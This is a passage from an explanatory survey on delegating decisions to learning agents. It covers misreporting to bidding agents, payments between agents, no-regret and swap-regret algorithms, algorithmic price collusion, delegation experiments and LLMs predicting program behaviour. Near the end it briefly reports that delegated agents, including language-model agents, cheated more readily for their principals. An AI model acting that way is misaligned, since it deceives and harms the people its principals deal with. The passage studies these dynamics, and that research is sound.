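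First-price rules don't protect the auctioneer's revenue from misreporting when several items are for sale. In one example, two users who each value a click at 1 compete for two advertising slots, the second of which gets half as many clicks as the first. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value allowed and the other reports about 0.54. The auctioneer receives 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both users tell the truth. Each user would prefer to be the one with the high report, but both lose money if both report high values, so the meta-game resembles Chicken. These figures come from a formula that Kolumbus and Nisan have not derived theoretically, though it closely matches simulations.

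*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) looks for auctions that keep truthful bidding optimal and help agents learn to bid their true values. Randomness can keep agents learning, but the auctioneer loses revenue if the item goes to the wrong bidder too often.

Advertisers may also misreport their budgets and cost targets, not only their values. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023) studies a meta-game in which advertisers choose the budgets and other constraints to give their bidding agents. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) examines when advertisers do best by reporting their true budgets or cost targets, and notes that a false report can change rivals' bids as well as the advertiser's own.

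### Letting agents pay each other

Users could let their agents change each other's payoffs directly instead of entering false ones. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies a meta-game in which users enter their true payoffs and decide how much their agents will pay other agents, out of the users' own winnings, after each combination of actions.

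In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, suppose user 1's agent pays user 2's agent 1.01 whenever user 2's agent cooperates. Cooperating previously lowered that agent's payoff by 1, so cooperation is now its dominant strategy. User 1's agent still learns to defect, and user 1 gets 4 − 1.01 = 2.99 while user 2 gets 1.01. Without payments, both would get 1.

User 2 can do better by making the same offer in return. Both agents then learn to cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each user gets 3. If one user withdrew its offer, the other user's agent would go back to defecting, and the user who withdrew would get only 1.01. Neither user can gain more than 0.01 by changing its offer. Full cooperation doesn't always follow. In Kolumbus and colleagues' example, the payoffs are less symmetrical, and at equilibrium one agent defects while paying the other to cooperate.

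With two users, payments can't leave either worse off in equilibrium than they would be without payments. A user who was worse off could restore the original game by returning everything its agent received and making no other payments. With three or more users, a user may lose from payments between the others and be unable to cancel them.

Payments can also hurt people who aren't players in the meta-game. In a second-price auction, the user with the highest value can have its agent pay the others a small amount for bidding zero. The user can also promise them a large sum if its own agent ever bids anything but its true value. Like Schelling's bet on the price of a house, this promise binds the agent with a penalty that the user almost never has to pay. The agent learns to bid its value and the others learn to bid zero, so the auctioneer's revenue falls to almost nothing.

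First-price auctions are also vulnerable to payments between agents, even though users of mean-based agents had no reason to misreport their values there. Suppose two users value the item at 1 and 0.5. Without payments, the first user wins at a price of about 0.5 and the second gets nothing. If the first user's agent pays the second's 0.25 whenever the second's agent bids zero, the users' average payoffs are about 0.56 and 0.25, and nearly all bids are below 0.25. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium between two users with mean-based agents, both users do better than without payments and the auctioneer earns less.

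Competition law restricts such payments between firms, but Kolumbus and colleagues point out that trading bots in blockchain markets already make largely unregulated payments that depend on other parties' actions.

### What users need to know

To misreport profitably, a user must predict how the other agents will respond. In the second-price auction, the user with a value of 0.4 gained by reporting a very high value because the rival reported only 0.5. If the rival had reported 0.9, the average price would have been about 0.45, and the user would have lost about 0.05 per auction.

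The analysis of the meta-game also assumes that the users know each other's true payoffs. Kolumbus and colleagues analyse payments under the same assumption and leave open how users would find an equilibrium. A user could try different entries, but each entry must stay in place long enough for the agents to adapt. In the matching-pennies variant, simulated agents came within about 0.005 of the equilibrium probabilities after 50,000 rounds. Running that many rounds may be practical in online advertising, but not in markets where firms make only a few decisions a year.

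All these results also take the learning algorithms as given. Even in the first-price auction, truthful reporting is optimal only for a certain class of algorithms, so a user who can replace the algorithm has another way to influence the outcome.

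## Which learning algorithm should a principal deploy?

In the Cournot game, a firm facing a no-regret algorithm can gain without reporting a false cost if it stops using a learning agent and produces 1/4 in every round. The rival's algorithm learns to produce 1/8, which gives the firm a Stackelberg leader's profit. Choosing how to play a long game is therefore itself a commitment, and the other side learns about it through play.

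### Algorithms in equilibrium with each other

Research on learning in games has mostly studied whether agents that all use the same algorithm reach an equilibrium of the base game. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, object that separate principals have no reason to choose the same algorithm, and they treat that choice as a move in a game between the principals. Two algorithms form a *learning equilibrium* if neither principal can raise its long-run average payoff by submitting a different one, whatever the payoffs of the base game turn out to be.

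The algorithms start without knowing those payoffs. If each agent can see both agents' actions and payoffs, the following pair works in any repeated two-player game with *k* actions each:

1. Player 1's algorithm plays each of its actions *k* times in a row, while player 2's runs through all its actions in order, *k* times over. After *k*² rounds (100 rounds for ten actions), both have seen every cell of the payoff table.
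2. Both algorithms calculate the same Nash equilibrium of the game they have discovered, and play it from then on.
3. If one agent departs from this schedule, the other punishes it by holding down its payoff. Brafman and Tennenholtz's method of punishment works even if the deviation has left part of the table unknown.

The equilibrium is *efficient* if the agents get close to their Nash payoffs, and deviating stops being beneficial, within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the precision required. Brafman and Tennenholtz also prove that a version exists in which the algorithms maximise the players' total payoff, which means mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

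These results depend on what the agents can see. An earlier version of the work, *Efficient Learning Equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), reports that an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist when monitoring is imperfect, for example when agents can't see each other's payoffs. One still exists if the agents always have the same payoffs.

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study agents that see only their own actions and payoffs, such as turbines in a wind farm that slow the wind for those behind them. Some algorithms lead such agents to the largest total payoff if they all use the same one. But Shah and Marden prove that for every such algorithm, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to another. With one well-known algorithm, a player can gain just by changing a parameter. If it sets the parameter to twice the value the others use,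 the group ends up maximising a total in which that player's payoff counts double.

Games that have learning equilibria usually have many, so principals who choose separately may submit incompatible algorithms. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, suggest that principals agree on a measure of total welfare and on a family of algorithms for maximising it. Their "learning tit-for-tat" agent learns one policy that maximises the sum of both players' payoffs and another that minimises its counterpart's payoff. It also tests whether the counterpart's recent actions match those of a cooperative learner. If they don't, it punishes the counterpart for one episode of 20 rounds.

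The test has to allow for mistakes, because a cooperative agent that is still learning sometimes acts in ways that look selfish. An opponent could exploit this tolerance, so Clifton and Riché built one that simulates the test and acts selfishly whenever it predicts that it will still pass. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, two learning tit-for-tat agents learned to cooperate. The exploiting agent also ended up cooperating, apparently because it came to predict that the test would detect its defections.

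### How a strategic opponent exploits a learner

Most learning algorithms in use don't punish. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a strategic player, the *optimizer*, facing a *learner* that uses a no-regret algorithm. It shows that in almost any game, the optimizer can average nearly its *Stackelberg value*, the most it could earn by publicly committing to a mixed strategy.

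Against a no-regret learner, the optimizer can play its best commitment in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. In Conitzer's example of mixed commitment, the row player can average 2.49 this way without having to convince anyone that it is bound to its strategy.

Against some learners, the optimizer can do better still by changing its behaviour over time. In this example from Deng and colleagues, with a small payoff set to 0.01, the optimizer chooses the row:

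| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whatever the learner does. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

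Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

- While the optimizer plays Top, the learner plays Left. By round 500, Left has a total of 5, Right has 0 and Mid has −500.
- After about five rounds of Bottom, Left's total has fallen to 0, and the learner switches to Right.
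- Mid now gains 1 per round, but it needs all 500 rounds to make up for its earlier losses. The learner therefore plays Right until the end.

The optimizer earns 2 in each of about 495 rounds, an average of 0.99 per round over the whole game. Deng and colleagues prove that, with the small payoff suitably chosen, the same plan earns nearly 1 per round against any mean-based algorithm, including multiplicative weights. In 2018, Mark Braverman and colleagues had found a similar effect in auctions, where a seller who keeps changing the auction can take everything a mean-based bidder would have gained.

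### Swap regret

The learner in this example has no regret in the ordinary sense. It earned about 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more. But each time it played Right after the switch, it would have earned 1 more by playing Mid. *Swap regret* counts such mistakes:

max over replacement rules of (total payoff if the learner had replaced each action according to the rule) − (total payoff earned).

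A replacement rule can assign a different substitute to each action. Here the best rule keeps Left and replaces Right with Mid, which would have earned the learner 495 more. The learner's swap regret is therefore 495, or about 0.5 per round, although its ordinary regret is 0.

A *no-swap-regret algorithm* makes swap regret per round approach zero, and Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to build one from an ordinary no-regret algorithm. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't average more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, having almost no swap regret means that the action in each group was close to a best response to the optimizer's average behaviour in those rounds. The optimizer could have got the same result by publicly committing to that average behaviour, so it earned no more than its Stackelberg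 value in any group.

Ordinary no-regret algorithms give the same protection if the learner has only two actions, because swap regret then vanishes whenever ordinary regret does. The column agent in the last section's example of false entries had only two actions, so no algorithm could have earned the row user more than its Stackelberg value of 3.5 in the long run.

### Is there a best algorithm?

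*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) partly supports the view that a principal who fears exploitation should always use a no-swap-regret algorithm. In the paper's model, a learner knows its own payoffs but not those of its opponent, the optimizer, which plays a best response to the learner's algorithm. One algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if the learner does at least as well with it for all optimizer payoffs and clearly better for some.

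No algorithm Pareto-dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm, but in large classes of games some other algorithm dominates multiplicative weights. A principal in those games has no good reason to use multiplicative weights.

The proofs replace each algorithm with its *menu*, the set of long-run outcomes that an optimizer can bring about by playing against it, where an outcome is how often each pair of actions occurs. Deploying an algorithm lets the optimizer choose from its menu. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu. The menu of every other no-regret algorithm contains these outcomes and may contain more.

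A larger menu can help the learner if an outcome that attracts the optimizer is also good for the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point to contract problems in which both sides gain when the learner uses an algorithm that the optimizer can manipulate. Infinitely many algorithms are Pareto-optimal, so the best choice depends on what the principal expects its opponent to want.

Even requiring no regret can lower the principal's payoff. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a no-regret agent learns to defect and earns 1 per round against an opponent who understands this. If the principal instead submits "cooperate until the other side defects, then defect forever", an opponent with the usual payoffs does best by cooperating, and each side gets 3. This algorithm has a regret of 1 per round because regret is calculated with the opponent's cooperation held fixed.

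A principal with some idea of the other side's payoffs can design its algorithm around them. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) assume that the learner knows how likely each of several types of opponent is, and show how to efficiently find the best no-regret algorithm. In effect, this algorithm offers one outcome for each type, which that type prefers to the others, and falls back on a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from all of them.

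Without the no-regret requirement, their method is efficient only if the game is small or there are few opponent types. They prove that a key step, deciding whether any algorithm can hold every type to given payoffs, is NP-hard, which suggests that no fast method exists for large problems. But if the principal cares only about the worst case, there is an efficient algorithm that maximises its payoff against the least favourable type.

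### High prices without threats

The choice of algorithm has attracted the most concern in pricing. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to charge high prices without being told to. When one algorithm cut its price, the other did too, and both then slowly returned to high prices. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments like these. On this view, if prices are high without such rewards and punishments, some seller must be failing to maximise its profit.

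Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues disprove this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024). In their main model, two sellers with no costs face a customer who will pay up to 1. The seller with the lower price makes the sale, and they split it if their prices are equal. A monopolist would charge 1. If the sellers choose prices once, each wants to undercut the other, and with 100 possible prices no equilibrium price is above 0.02.

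Suppose seller 1 deploys a no-regret algorithm, and seller 2 picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round, regardless of what seller 1 does. At a price of *p*, seller 1 makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) per round on average, which is largest at *p* = 1/2. Its algorithm learns to charge about 1/2 and earns 1/4 per round. Seller 2 makes the sale when its own price is below 1/2, so it earns 1/8. The customer pays 3/8 on average, far above the competitive price.

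Seller 2 can do better with a different distribution. Suppose it chooses prices so that the chance of its price being above *p* is *c*/*p*, for every *p* from *c* up to just below 1. Seller 1 then averages *p* × *c*/*p* = *c* at any price in this range. By making its highest price very slightly more likely, seller 2 can lead seller 1 to charge almost 1. Seller 2 makes the sale whenever its own price is lower, and averages

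*c* × ln(1/*c*),

which is largest at *c* = 1/*e*, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and the customer pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find nearly the same figure numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

Suppose seller 1 uses a no-swap-regret algorithm and seller 2 plays a fixed distribution that earns it almost exactly its Stackelberg value. Then neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by changing its algorithm. Seller 1's algorithm already learns the best response to a fixed distribution, and seller 2 can't earn more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner.

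Seller 2 never reacts, so it can't be threatening anyone. Seller 1's algorithm has no rule for punishing a rival, but its ordinary learning has the same effect as a threat. In any single round, seller 2 could earn almost 1 by charging slightly less than seller 1. It doesn't do this regularly because seller 1's algorithm would learn to charge less.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove a broader result with much weaker guarantees. If one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other earns at least as much as random pricing would, both sellers get at least a fixed share of the monopoly profit, however fine the price grid. The share their proof guarantees for random pricing is only about 1%.

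This works only if the sellers' algorithms differ. If both use mean-based no-regret algorithms, or both use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level. Other researchers have proposed swap regret as a test for collusion, which a regulator could apply to each seller's record of prices. But in the equilibrium above, both sellers profit from high prices, including the one that passes the test.

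Checking both sellers for ordinary regret would not be enough either. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) proves that for any outcome consistent with two players' regret guarantees, some pair of algorithms with those guarantees converges to it. Nadav and Piliouras showed in 2010 that such outcomes include high prices in this kind of pricing game. Two sellers could therefore deploy no-regret algorithms designed together to keep prices high.

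High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, start with *N* sellers whose algorithms form an equilibrium, possibly at the monopoly price. One seller with no more than the median profit then switches to no-regret pricing, which models a person taking over from an algorithm. The average market price falls to at most about (ln *N* + 1)/*N*. This bound is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. However, the price can stay high if the remaining algorithms can tell who has switched and adapt to it.

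### Tuning the same algorithm

Calvano and colleagues gave both sellers the same algorithm, Q-learning, with the same settings. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, ask whether competing designers would choose such settings. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given the rival's last price. Its designer chooses three numbers:

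- The *learning rate* determines how far each new result changes an estimate.
- The *exploration rate* is the probability of choosing a price at random instead of the one that looks best.
- The *discount factor* determines how much future profits count.

The agents choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, and the number of units they buy is 6 minus that seller's price. If both sellers charge 3, they split the sales and each earns 4.5, but either could earn 8 by charging 2 instead. In a single round, both charging 1 is an equilibrium that earns each seller 2.5.

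Carissimo and colleagues allowed ten values for each setting, so each designer had 1,000 options. They simulated all one million pairings, running each 40 times for 40,000 rounds. A designer's payoff was its agent's average profit over all rounds, including those when it was still learning.

This meta-game had a single equilibrium, in which both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. The agents chose more than a quarter of their prices at random and gave little weight to the future. Prices kept changing, and profits were only slightly above the competitive level.

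Some other pairs of settings earned the designers more in total. In the pairs on the Pareto frontier, where neither designer could do better without the other doing worse, one agent learned quickly, explored often and gave future profit a lot of weight, while the other learned slowly, explored little and gave most weight to immediate profit. The slower learner earned more. None of these pairs was an equilibrium, since at least one designer could have gained by changing its settings. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices are a sign that someone has coordinated the settings, which they call "algorithm orchestration". This could happen if a platform supplies pricing software to competing sellers.

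The simulations support this conclusion only for the settings they included. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the agents explored less over time. Carissimo and colleagues argue that competing designers wouldn't choose this, but they let designers choose only among fixed exploration rates, so no designer could have chosen a declining one.

They also propose a test for regulators. If two sellers' prices are noisy, similar to each other and close to the bottom of the range, the test accepts that the designers may have been competing. If the prices differ systematically between the sellers, the test rejects competition. It would therefore reject competition in the equilibrium with a no-swap-regret seller, where one seller's prices stay near the top of the range and the other's vary widely. Yet neither of those sellers could gain by changing its algorithm, and they need not have coordinated.

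### Choosing how fast to learn

Firms can also profit from algorithms that always end up at competitive prices, if they take long enough to get there. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study two firms that each choose between a high and a low price:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| **Low** | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the low price is defection. Each firm's algorithm charges the high price with some probability and continuously adjusts that probability in the direction that raises current profit. Lowering it always raises current profit, so both firms end up charging the low price. Each firm chooses only how fast its algorithm adjusts, and its payoff is its total profit over time, with later profits counting for less.

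Although the low price always earns more, a firm may not do best by adjusting to it as fast as possible, because its speed affects its rival. Charging the low price instead of the high one gains a firm 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if it is low. So if firm 1 moves to the low price quickly, firm 2 gains more by following, and its algorithm adjusts faster too. Firm 1 then has less time to undercut a rival still charging the high price.

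Askenazi-Golan and colleagues calculate the best speeds when both firms start with a 90% chance of charging the high price and the discount rate is 1. If firm 2's speed is 1, firm 1 does best with a speed of about 0.91. If both firms choose their speeds strategically, there is an equilibrium where both speeds are about 0.48. Compared with speeds of 1, the chance of a high price then takes about 2.5 units of time to fall to zero instead of 1.2, and each firm's discounted average profit is about 4.3 instead of 2.5.

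More patient firms choose slower algorithms, because the equilibrium speed is proportional to the discount rate. If the discount rate were halved, the firms would halve their speeds and prices would take twice as long to fall.

Slow learning helps a firm in this game because the prices are strategic complements. If undercutting a high-priced rival gained a firm more than undercutting a low-priced one, a faster algorithm would slow the rival down, and each firm would want to be as fast as possible. Players also want to be as fast as possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections, where defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does, so a player's speed has no effect on the rival. In both cases, the meta-game has no equilibrium if speed has no upper limit. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, even with complements, a slow equilibrium exists only for certain payoffs and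 starting prices.

Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found in 2023 that a firm can profit from slower pricing technology. In their model, firms choose how often their algorithms can change prices. A firm with slower technology is committed to each price for a while, and a faster rival responds to that price much as a Stackelberg follower would. They also found that these differences in speed can raise prices.

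### Why the pricing studies disagree

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they allow different algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues allow any algorithm, and their high-price equilibrium combines two very different ones. Carissimo and colleagues' menu includes neither a no-swap-regret algorithm nor a carefully chosen distribution of prices, so their simulations can't rule out that equilibrium. In some of their most profitable pairs, one agent similarly prices almost at random and the other takes advantage of it, but these pairs aren't equilibria because at least one designer could gain by changing its agent's settings. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues allow only rules that lead to the low price, so high prices can't last in their model.

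The order of moves affects how sellers would reach a high-price equilibrium more than whether one exists. If seller 1 deploys a no-regret algorithm first and seller 2 can study it, seller 2 raises prices just by looking for its most profitable response. If they choose at the same time, the same pair of algorithms is still an equilibrium, but seller 2 has to anticipate seller 1's choice. Designers in the other two studies choose simultaneously.

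The results also depend on whether early profits count. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues average profits over a game so long that the early rounds hardly matter. If Askenazi-Golan and colleagues had done this, the firms would have earned −1 at every learning speed and had no reason to choose slow algorithms. When Carissimo and colleagues counted only profits after learning had finished, instead of including those earned during learning, the equilibrium exploration rate rose from 0.278 to 0.44 and the discount factor from 0.22 to 0.99. Exploration during learning then doesn't reduce the profits that count, and agents that give the future so much weight have more reason to avoid a price war. Calvano and colleagues also judged their algorithms after learning had finished, but a firm that lets an algorithm learn in a real market loses profit when the algorithm makes mistakes.

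### What real markets can show

Collina and colleagues cite several field studies that found higher prices where firms use pricing algorithms, including one by Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) on petrol stations in Germany. These studies suggest that the problem isn't confined to simulations.

But an investigator can't tell from higher prices what the algorithms' designers intended. Prices could rise because algorithms learned to punish price cuts, because one firm found a profitable response to another's no-regret algorithm, because firms chose slow algorithms, or because one supplier tuned the software of several competitors. Only the last case would require anyone to coordinate the designs. To tell the cases apart, the investigator would need to know which algorithms the firms use, who chose their settings and what alternatives they considered. Carissimo and colleagues call the lack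 of such knowledge the greatest limitation of their work.

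## What do people and language models do when they submit policies?

Experimenters, unlike people who study real markets, can set the payoffs, decide which policies are available, and record every choice. Their results often differ from the predictions in earlier sections, usually because the delegates don't respond to one another as equilibrium theory assumes.

### Do owners offer the sales bonus?

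In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the owners' dilemma from Fershtman and Judd's model on 72 students in Berlin. Each firm had one student as owner and another as manager. In each of 15 "years", both owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a sales bonus. Everyone in the market saw the contracts, and each manager then chose to produce 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. Apart from small adjustments to the payoffs, the price was 60 minus total output and production cost nothing.

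If managers respond optimally, the owners' profits are 16 times those in the earlier table, so offering the bonus is the dominant strategy. An owner who alone offers it earns 448, compared with 400 if neither does.

Owners offered the bonus in only 109 of 540 choices, or 20%. The rate was 18% when the same firms met throughout and 16% when firms changed rivals every year. It was 27% when firms changed rivals every year and managers chose quantities once a year instead of four times. Ordinary cooperation may explain some of the owners' reluctance to offer the bonus, but people in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments usually cooperate less as they gain experience. Here, in the version with new rivals and four decisions a year, no owner offered the bonus in the last five years.

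The managers' behaviour explains most of the result. The table shows average quantities when only one of the two managers had a sales bonus.

| | Predicted | Same rival | New rival, four decisions a year | New rival, one decision a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager with the bonus** | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| **Manager paid for profit alone** | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |

A manager paid for profit alone would have earned more by giving way to the aggressive rival, but typically didn't. When the same firms met throughout, an owner who was alone in offering the bonus earned about 293 points on average, while two owners who both rewarded profit alone earned roughly 420 each. Given how managers behaved, rewarding profit alone was the dominant strategy in all three versions. Huck and colleagues suggest that managers disliked earning less than their rivals and punished aggressive ones.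 The bonus contract was visible and binding, but it had little value as a commitment because the rival manager usually didn't give way.

*Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly* (Du, Ye and Heywood, 2013) studied competition between a private owner who wants profit and a public owner who wants to maximise welfare. When a robot replaced the human manager, both kinds of owner put about as much weight on sales as the theory predicts.

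Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, tested whether owners want aggressive delegates when actions are substitutes and restrained ones when they are complements. Their 180 participants played as principals or delegates. Each principal chose a weight *w* between 0 and 2, and its delegate's pay was

*w* × own principal's payoff + (1 − *w*) × other principal's payoff.

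A weight above 1 rewards the delegate for hurting the other principal, and a weight below 1 rewards it for helping. Principals chose an average weight of 1.38 with substitutes, close to the equilibrium of 1.4, and 1.19 with complements, where the equilibrium was 0.6. They were less competitive with complements, as predicted, but they didn't reward cooperation.

The delegates' behaviour again helps explain this. With complements, a higher action helps the other side, and delegates chose 7.3 on average, above the equilibrium of 6.6 for their actual contracts. Because delegates already cooperated more than their pay justified, principals had little reason to reward cooperation.

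Potters and Yang's results for substitutes support the theory much better than those of Huck and colleagues. One difference is that Potters and Yang's principals could tie pay to the other side's payoff, not only to sales. Potters and Yang report that Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues (2016) also found more aggressive behaviour when managers' pay fell as their competitors' profits rose.

Potters and Yang also cite some evidence from real executive pay. A 2018 study by Bloomfield found that revenue-based pay becomes more common as an industry becomes more concentrated, but only in industries where firms compete on quantity. The pattern appeared only after firms had to disclose their pay contracts, which fits the theory that hidden contracts can't influence rivals. Such data are harder to interpret than experiments because pay may affect competition and competition may also affect pay.

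### Bargaining through a delegate

In an *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection usually leaves both with nothing. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was compulsory or optional. A proposer shouldn't need a delegate if the responder cares only about money, because such a responder would accept almost any offer. One possible reason delegates help, mentioned by Huck and colleagues, is that responders are less willing to punish an unfair proposer if rejecting the offer would also hurt the delegate.

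*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports that Fershtman and Gneezy found that responders also benefited from delegates whose incentives the proposer could see. When proposers couldn't see the delegation, they expected the delegate to accept tougher offers, so the responder's share fell.

Koçkesen and Ok argue that a proposer who sees that the responder has hired a delegate should infer that the delegate's secret contract is tough. The proposers in this experiment assumed the opposite. But the inference depends on the responder having chosen to pay for a delegate, and Chlaß and Miettinen describe the delegates as mandated, so the proposers could not infer anything about the responder's plans from the presence of a delegate.

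Delegates don't always make proposals tougher. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (2015), Choy, Hamman and colleagues had principals hire agents from a competitive market to make their proposals. Responders received significantly higher offers when principals had to use agents than when principals made the proposals themselves. They attribute the difference from earlier studies partly to responders' power to reject offers and partly to how principals paid their agents.

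A delegate can also take the blame for an unfair offer. In the false delegation experiment mentioned earlier (*Lying about Delegation*), responders accepted poor offers more readily when proposers could lie about who had decided. About 20% of the potential delegates refused to help a dishonest proposer. Responders accepted poor offers most often when delegates could refuse.

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitment without a delegate. Two people divided €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit irrevocably to a minimum share, and the proposer saw this before making an offer. A responder who cares only about money should demand €10, which leaves the proposer €2, the same as if they failed to agree. Responders instead demanded about half or slightly more. In another version, both players could commit simultaneously,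 and most demands were again close to an equal split, although proposers had nothing to gain by committing.

In later rounds, almost all pairs reached agreement in both versions with commitments, while costly rejections remained common in the ordinary ultimatum game. So commitment made bargaining more efficient, but people didn't use it to take nearly everything. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. It is unclear whether people would show the same restraint with far more than €12 at stake.

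### Writing a strategy in advance

A contract or a minimum demand is only part of a policy. In *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players*, Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich (1997) asked the 23 participants in a student seminar to write complete strategies for a 20-period Cournot game between two non-identical firms. The participants first played the game themselves in three rounds, then programmed strategies in three more rounds, and the programs competed in computer tournaments.

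Participants typically began by choosing an "ideal point", a pair of quantities they considered fair and both firms would prefer to competing. Their programs then followed a "measure-for-measure policy". If the rival moved towards the ideal point, the program moved towards it by a similar amount, and if the rival moved away, so did the program. In the report's symmetric Cournot game, such a program might aim for 1/8 each and cut production step by step from 1/6 as its rival did the same. Participants' final programs rarely tried to predict the rival's output or calculate a best response.

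Selten and colleagues found that strategies tended to be more successful the more they resembled this typical pattern. This shows that the pattern worked against the other students' programs, but it may not be a best response to every program. The pattern resembles tit for tat, except that it allows for degrees of cooperation and requires players to agree, at least roughly, on what is fair.

Programming can also change what people try to achieve. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch presented people with a social dilemma involving autonomous vehicles. Participants programmed their vehicles to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to a press release from Gratch's institute, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*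 (2019). Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the researchers had expected more selfish behaviour, based on earlier work on human intermediaries.

Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found a similar benefit in a *collective-risk dilemma*, where group members must together reach a target or risk a loss, and each would prefer that the others pay. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the groups succeeded significantly more often when participants chose a ready-made agent or programmed their own.

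Two explanations are possible. Han and colleagues describe delegation as a behavioural commitment, because once the agent is playing, its principal can't abandon the plan out of disappointment or anger. De Melo and colleagues instead argue that programming makes the immediate reward for selfishness less prominent, so people choose a more cooperative policy in the first place. Neither explanation requires the other players to see the policy and respond to it, whereas Schelling's commitments do.

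In another experiment by Han and colleagues, participants could revise their agents. They still aimed to reach the target, and a bad first round seemed to influence them less than it influenced people who played for themselves. This suggests the benefit doesn't depend entirely on being unable to change the policy. But rewriting an agent is different from reacting move by move, so the result doesn't fully separate the explanations. A clearer test would have some people write a plan and then play freely, to see whether planning alone makes them more cooperative.

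Groups in the collective-risk experiments were more successful when participants delegated, but participants' gains were very unequal, and most said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. Han and colleagues review a series of experiments in which delegation also increased dishonesty, and people preferred agents that would cheat without being explicitly told to. Further experiments with language models as the agents supported this finding. How a principal gives instructions may therefore matter as much as whether it delegates.

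In experiments like these, the software usually enforces the rules and everyone knows it, so participants don't have to wonder whether a rival has secretly replaced its contract or program. The stakes are also small. In the longer sessions run by Huck and colleagues, students earned about 38 Deutsche marks in 90 minutes. Such experiments show how people respond to commitments they have reason to believe, but not whether they would trust a rival's claim to be bound when a company's future depended on it.

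### Language models as authors of programs

Language models can write and read programs much faster than people, so researchers can use them to test program games that earlier work studied mainly through proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

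They also removed clues from the code. One version had no comments and replaced the class names, which often reveal the strategy, with meaningless ones. In another version, almost all names were random strings. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for some of the models.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | Nearly all names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
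| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering immediately | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The best models clearly followed the logic of the code rather than just recognising names. They made more mistakes with programs that used random numbers. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. But the test is easier than predicting a match between two programs that read each other, because the opponent's behaviour is fixed.

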